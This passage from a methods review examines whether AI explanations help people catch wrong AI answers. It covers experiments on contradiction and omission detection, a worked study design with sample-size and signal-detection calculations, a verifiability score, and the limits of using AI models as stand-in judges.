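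The physician study proposes testing this by pairing both right and wrong answers with extracts that support the answer, extracts that are only on the same topic, extracts that contradict it, or no extracts. This would separate the effect of the evidence from physicians' opinion of it.

### People notice contradictions more than gaps

When people had only an explanation, they often caught errors by noticing that it contradicted itself. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, this accounted for 40.7% of the cases in which people rejected a wrong explanation. For example, one explanation called a claim about a politician's death and burial false, then gave facts that matched the claim. When people also had the Wikipedia paragraphs, they relied mainly on those.

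Kim and colleagues found something similar. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the AI stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. So a contradiction in an explanation can help people catch a wrong answer, but most people still accepted the answer even when the contradiction was easy to check.

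These contradictions may be more common in experiments than in ordinary use. The researchers produced wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the incorrect answer was correct. A model asked to defend a false answer may easily include facts that contradict it. When a model is itself mistaken, its supporting facts may also be wrong, and the explanation can be consistent.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some chains of reasoning intact and planted one type of error in the others, then asked people whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

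| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

The first row gives a baseline for how often people report errors in sound reasoning. Compared with that rate, a contradiction raised reports by about 54 points and an omission by only 24. The researchers also found that omissions were the most common flaw in real reasoning from such models. People mostly failed to notice that something was missing even though the question had told them to look for errors, so they might miss more in ordinary use.

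When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that people reported an error were about 40% lower than with neutral wording, though they didn't agree with the verdict any more often.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors (*r* = −0.29). They suggest that people stop examining the reasoning once they like the conclusion. This is plausible, but people reported errors before they rated their agreement. The correlation could therefore also arise because people who spotted a contradiction agreed less, which would be a proper use of the reasoning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record each person's own view of the situation before showing the model's verdict, then randomly assign a verdict that matches or opposes it. If people miss more planted errors when the verdict matches their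 view, agreement does make them less careful.

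## A worked design for comparing output formats

This study design tests whether a new way of presenting AI answers makes them easier to check. It compares three output formats: a bare answer, the answer with a one-sided rationale, and the answer in a format meant for checking.

### Questions, answers and formats

The questions are about long public documents, such as company accounts and technical manuals. Each has one correct answer, and finding it takes several steps, such as combining figures from different tables and footnotes. Every judge can open the document, because otherwise those who saw only an answer would have nothing to check it against.

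Current models must still make many mistakes on the task, and popular tests are often too easy. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3 on 200 competition problems from MATH500, and it scored 98%, or about four errors. At that rate, collecting 120 wrong answers would take 6,000 questions. If the model were wrong 30% of the time, 400 would be enough. An older, weaker model would make errors more often, but its errors might be easier to spot than those of the models people use now.

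From a larger pool, the researcher picks 120 right and 120 wrong answers, matching the two sets on how hard the questions are for people working alone. The model answers each question only once, so that all three formats contain the same answer. It then writes the longer versions from the same instructions whether it was right or wrong, without seeing the answer key:

- **Bare answer:** the answer on its own.
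- **One-sided rationale:** the answer and up to 200 words on why it is correct.
- **Checkable format:** the answer and up to 200 words that list each fact it depends on, quote the passage that supports each fact, and give the best evidence for a different answer.

The equal word limits stop the checkable format from winning just because it gives judges more to read.

Sometimes the model will give a wrong answer and then contradict it in the checkable version below. The researcher should keep these cases, because the format is supposed to expose mistakes. But a real product could correct the answer when this happens, so the researcher should report the results with and without these cases.

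### Procedure and outcomes

Each judge sees only one format, because using the checkable format might make someone more suspicious of bare answers. Each judge rules on ten right and ten wrong answers, which the software picks at random from the pool and shows in random order. The instructions tell judges that the AI makes mistakes but not how often, and they get no feedback until the end, so they can't learn how many answers to accept. They earn the same bonus for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one.

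Judges don't solve the questions before seeing the AI's answers, because committing to their own answers might change how they respond to the AI's. A separate group answers the same questions without AI to measure how well people do alone.

Online judges might also ask another AI for help. Zhu and colleagues used software that logged events such as switching tabs, copying text or hiding the window, and ended the session after three serious ones. The software recorded at least one event for 7 of their 19 participants, though some events may have been accidental.

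Before collecting data, the researcher registers acceptance of wrong answers and the acceptance gap as the two main outcomes. The checkable format succeeds only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers and widens the gap compared with the bare answer. Both changes are needed because a drop in acceptance of wrong answers alone could mean that judges have become suspicious of everything, while a wider gap alone could mean that they accept more right answers but miss just as many errors.

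If the format succeeds, the researcher compares it with the one-sided rationale in the same way. Because the second comparison counts only if the first succeeds, running both doesn't require a stricter significance threshold.

The registered plan should also specify that the gap is measured in percentage points. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds, and the two scales can give opposite results. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% on right answers and from 50% to 82% on wrong ones, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. But judges have improved on the odds scale, because the odds of accepting a right answer go from 1.5 times the odds of accepting a wrong one to about twice.

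### How many judges the study needs

Suppose judges accept 50% of wrong answers in one format and 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs the following number of judgments on wrong answers in each format:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the study's power. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes the same sample size.

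The formula assumes independent judgments, such as one each from 385 people. But some people accept nearly everything and others are strict, so ten judgments from one person contain less information than ten from different people. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's judgments are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgments from different people, and 1 if each person's judgments are all the same.

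*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which it applies to students taught in groups. The researcher multiplies the sample size by 1 + ICC × (*m* − 1). ICC is the intraclass correlation, and *m* is the size of each group, which here is the number of judgments per person. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* confirms that the correction also works for yes-or-no outcomes if the groups are equal in size.

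With ten wrong answers per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. This raises the 385 judgments needed per format to about 730, or 73 judges. Most correlations in studies of groups fall between 0 and 0.2. Across that range, the study would need 39 to 108 judges per format, so a pilot should estimate the correlation for this task.

By the same formula, the study by Palod and colleagues had at best about a 30% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in how often participants accepted wrong answers.

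Detecting a change in the acceptance gap takes more data because it involves comparing four rates instead of two, each subject to chance. Suppose acceptance of right answers rises from 60% to 65% and acceptance of wrong answers falls from 50% to 45%, widening the gap by ten points. Detecting this takes about 760 independent judgments on right answers and 760 on wrong ones for each format, roughly twice as many of each as before.

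The number of judges this requires depends on how they differ. A lenient judge accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, so leniency has little effect on the gap between the two acceptance rates. If judges differed only in leniency, about 70 per format would be enough. If their acceptance of right answers were unrelated to their acceptance of wrong ones, the full multiplier of 1.9 would apply and the study would need about 145.

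### Questions are a sample too

These calculations treat the questions as fixed. But a researcher who recommends a format is making a claim about how it will work on other questions, so the questions are a sample, just as the judges are. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1973 paper by Clark for this argument.

A format might help people spot some errors but not others. If its true effect on acceptance varies between wrong answers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of wrong answers alone creates a margin of error of 1.96 × 15 / √*k* points, where *k* is the number of different wrong answers in the study.

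| Different wrong answers | Margin of error from the choice of questions (points) |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±14.7 |
| 10 | ±9.3 |
| 40 | ±4.6 |
| 120 | ±2.7 |

Adding judges doesn't reduce this margin, so the design uses 120 wrong answers, of which each judge sees only ten. With 200 judges per format (600 in total), it has about 80% power to detect a ten-point change in the gap, even if none of the variation between judges cancels out. The final analysis should use a mixed model that treats both judges and questions as random samples and lets the format's effect vary by question.

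The 15-point figure is a guess, and a pilot should check it. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* provides methods for calculating power when a sample of people responds to a sample of questions. Simulation is another option, which *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests for small samples and for very rare or very common outcomes.

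*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) shows how to choose a sample size by simulation. The researchers fitted a mixed model to a pilot with 57 people, used it to simulate results for studies of 100 to 500 people, and checked how often they could detect the effects at each size. They chose 300 people, which gave more than 80% power. Anyone copying this method should take the amount of variation from the pilot but decide separately how small an effect is worth detecting, because effects estimated from 57 people can easily be much too large or too small.

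The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that five to ten well-chosen questions can be more than enough in many situations, and recommends plotting the effect for each one to look for inconsistencies. That approach is good for finding out why a format works, since a plot might show that the whole benefit comes from one badly worded question. Claims about a format in general still need a larger sample of questions. The researcher should make the plot in this study too, but only about 17 judges per format will see each answer, so it will reveal only large differences.

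### Interpreting the results

The table gives invented results for the bare answer and three other formats, to show the patterns that a new format might produce.

| Format | Acceptance on right answers | Acceptance on wrong answers | Acceptance gap (points) | Accuracy, half of answers right | Accuracy, 90% of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60% | 50% | 10 | 55% | 59% |
| Persuasive | 75% | 65% | 10 | 55% | 71% |
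| Checkable | 70% | 40% | 30 | 65% | 69% |
| Suspicion-raising | 50% | 30% | 20 | 60% | 52% |

The accuracy columns weight the two acceptance rates by the share of right answers. When half the answers are right, the checkable format gives the highest accuracy, and the persuasive format is no better than the bare answer. When 90% are right, which is more realistic for many uses, the persuasive format gives the highest accuracy, even though judges who see it accept the most wrong answers and the gap between their two acceptance rates is no wider than with the bare answer. The persuasive format overtakes the checkable one once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time.

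Blind acceptance would score 90%, higher than any format in the last column.

The persuasive format's lead also depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, judges using the checkable format would accept 25 fewer wrong answers than those using the persuasive format, but reject 45 more right ones. The checkable format is therefore better if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

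The suspicion-raising format is harder to judge. It widened the gap by ten points, so judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also rejected half of the right answers. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can measure these two changes separately. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to study AI models as judges.

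The method assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, that these impressions follow a normal distribution, and that the judge accepts any answer above a personal threshold. Its two measures use *z*, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

- **Discriminability:** *z*(acceptance on right answers) − *z*(acceptance on wrong answers). Higher values mean that judges are better at telling answers apart.
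- **Criterion:** minus the average of the same two *z* values. Higher values mean that judges are stricter.

| Format | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Persuasive | 0.29 | −0.53 |
| Checkable | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Suspicion-raising | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The persuasive format made judges more lenient but barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The checkable format made them better at this without changing how strict they were. The suspicion-raising format made them somewhat stricter and somewhat better at telling right from wrong answers. If it had only made them stricter, they would have accepted about 39% of right answers instead of 50%. A follow-up study could test whether a bare answer with a short warning works as well.

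### An existing score for error verifiability

In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a score for how well a model's justifications help readers judge its answers. Their method has an answer-only setting, in which a rater rules on an answer without any reasoning, and an answer-with-justification setting, in which the rater also sees the model's reasoning. The answer-only rulings sort the answers into four groups:

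- wrong answers that the rater accepted
- wrong answers that the rater rejected
- right answers that the rater accepted
- right answers that the rater rejected

The score is raters' accuracy when they see the justification, averaged across the four groups with equal weight, however few answers a group contains. A rater who accepts everything gets 0% on both groups of wrong answers and 100% on both groups of right ones, and so scores 50% even if the model is nearly always right.

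This balance makes the score better than raw accuracy, but the score can be high even when the justifications had no effect. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time in both settings and their mistakes fall on random answers. They would be right about 80% of the time in every group and score 0.8 without using the justifications. To show that the justifications helped, a researcher would need to collect a second set of answer-only rulings and score them the same way.

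#### Checking the raters against students

Zhu and colleagues used three AI models as raters and compared the models' judgments of 40 answers with those of the 19 undergraduates in their experiment. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

When both saw the justification, kappa between models and students was 0.50. With the answer alone, it was 0.07 if the models ruled immediately and 0.48 if they could reason first. The paper calls the agreement high, but by common rules of thumb 0.5 is only moderate. The 0.07 is so low partly because the researchers picked the 40 answers so that immediate answer-only rulings were wrong on half of them.

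Whether justifications appear to help also depends on whether the model raters can reason before ruling. Models that ruled immediately in both conditions were 55.0% accurate without justifications and 84.8% accurate with them. Models that could reason first were already 85.0% accurate without justifications, so justifications seemed to add nothing, as with the students. Zhu and colleagues chose the combination that best matched the students, letting models reason when they saw only the answer and having them rule immediately when they also saw a justification.

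#### Improving the justifications

Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably raise the score. On the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test, numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language each lowered the score for every model. Making uncertain answers sound less confident had little effect.

Two methods that added information did better. "Reflect-and-rephrase" compares the model's response with other responses to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out possible errors. It raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but did not consistently raise it on factual questions. "Oracle-rephrase" has a stronger model check every claim and adds a visible note to any claim the stronger model finds false or can't verify. It raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

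Much of the improvement came from raters catching more wrong answers. In the answer-only setting, raters accepted some of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Raters caught 29% of these without the stronger model's notes and 51% with them.

These gains come entirely from AI raters, so they don't show that either method helps people. The second method also gives the reader another AI's opinion. A human study should include a group that sees the bare answer and the stronger model's overall verdict, to test whether the detailed notes add anything.

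Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to have lower scores, especially on wrong answers. They suggest that training makes models more persuasive without making their errors easier to detect. But a more accurate model's remaining errors are probably on harder questions, which could produce the same pattern. More accurate models also make very few errors. Qwen3 made about four on MATH500, and these determine half of its score, so the score could change a lot if the answer key is wrong on even one of those problems.

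### Can AI models replace the judges?

A study with 600 people is expensive, and model judges could do the same work in an afternoon. Models are the right participants if the question is how models behave as judges, a role they now have in much AI training and testing. Using them to predict how people would respond is riskier.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human experiments to see whether the models would rank types of explanation in the same order as people had. In the original reliance experiment, people were most accurate when the AI's advice came with similar examples, less accurate without AI, and least accurate when the advice came with the features that had influenced the AI. The models' average rank correlation with this order was 0.67, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship.

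All 14 correlations were positive, which is encouraging, but three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, and a random ranking scores 0.5 or more half the time. Only four of the models reproduced the human order exactly. On a second version of the task, which used short biographies, the models did so well without advice that it could improve their performance only a little. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement tests with people, mainly for comparing very different kinds of explanation.

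The most important comparison in the worked study is the change in the acceptance gap. This is an interaction, because it measures whether the format's effect differs between right and wrong answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews large studies in which models often predicted the direction of experimental effects but had more trouble predicting interactions and sometimes distorted the size of effects.

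Models can also show effects that people don't. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues, who replicated 156 experiments using models in place of people. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A format that looks effective in tests with model judges could therefore fail to help human judges.

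Models can predict individual judgments accurately and still distort the comparison between formats. If one format sways models slightly more than it sways people, the error falls entirely on that format. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which predictions that were 90% accurate still biased the estimated effect by about 30%.

Cai and colleagues had fourteen models judge 180 answers to questions about images, changing only the explanation. Ordinary explanations made the models reject about 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 11 points fewer right ones, while their accuracy fell by less than two points. Explanations often affect people similarly. But generic text that gave no reasons made the models slightly stricter, whereas random highlights made people accept more answers in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. The tasks were very different, so this is only a hint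 that models and people respond differently to uninformative explanations.

The choice of model matters too. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they were given explanations, so a researcher who tested only one of these would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Before the main study, models can still help find confusing instructions and narrow twenty possible formats down to two or three for people to test. They can also extend a human study through statistical calibration, which Hullman and colleagues prefer to simply replacing people with models. People and models judge some of the same answers, and the researcher uses the differences to statistically adjust the models' judgments on the rest. Under explicit assumptions this gives unbiased estimates, but it does little to reduce the number of human judgments needed if the models predict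 people poorly.

### A checklist for published studies

| What to check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Did a comparison group see the same answers without the explanation? | Crediting the explanation with the effect of the answer |
| Did every format contain identical answers? | Mistaking better answers for a better format |
| Does the paper report acceptance on right and wrong answers separately? | Mistaking more trust or more suspicion for better judgment |
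| How often was the AI right, and what would accepting everything have scored? | Treating blind acceptance as skill |
| How well did people do on the same questions without AI? | Crediting the format for what judges already knew |
| How many different wrong answers did the study include? | Generalising from a few unusual errors |
| Does the analysis account for repeated judgments by the same person and on the same question? | Treating related judgments as independent, which makes chance results look significant |
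| Did the researchers directly test the difference they claim? | Inferring a difference because one result was significant and another wasn't |
| If the paper reports no effect, how large an effect does the interval allow? | Treating a small study as proof that nothing happened |
| Did the researchers choose the main outcomes before seeing the data? | Presenting the best of many results as the main finding |
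| Did the AI make the errors itself, or did the researchers plant them? | Assuming that people catch real errors as easily as invented ones |
| Did the explanation's author know which answers were right? | Testing explanations that give away the correct answer |
| Were the judges people or models? | Applying results about models to people |
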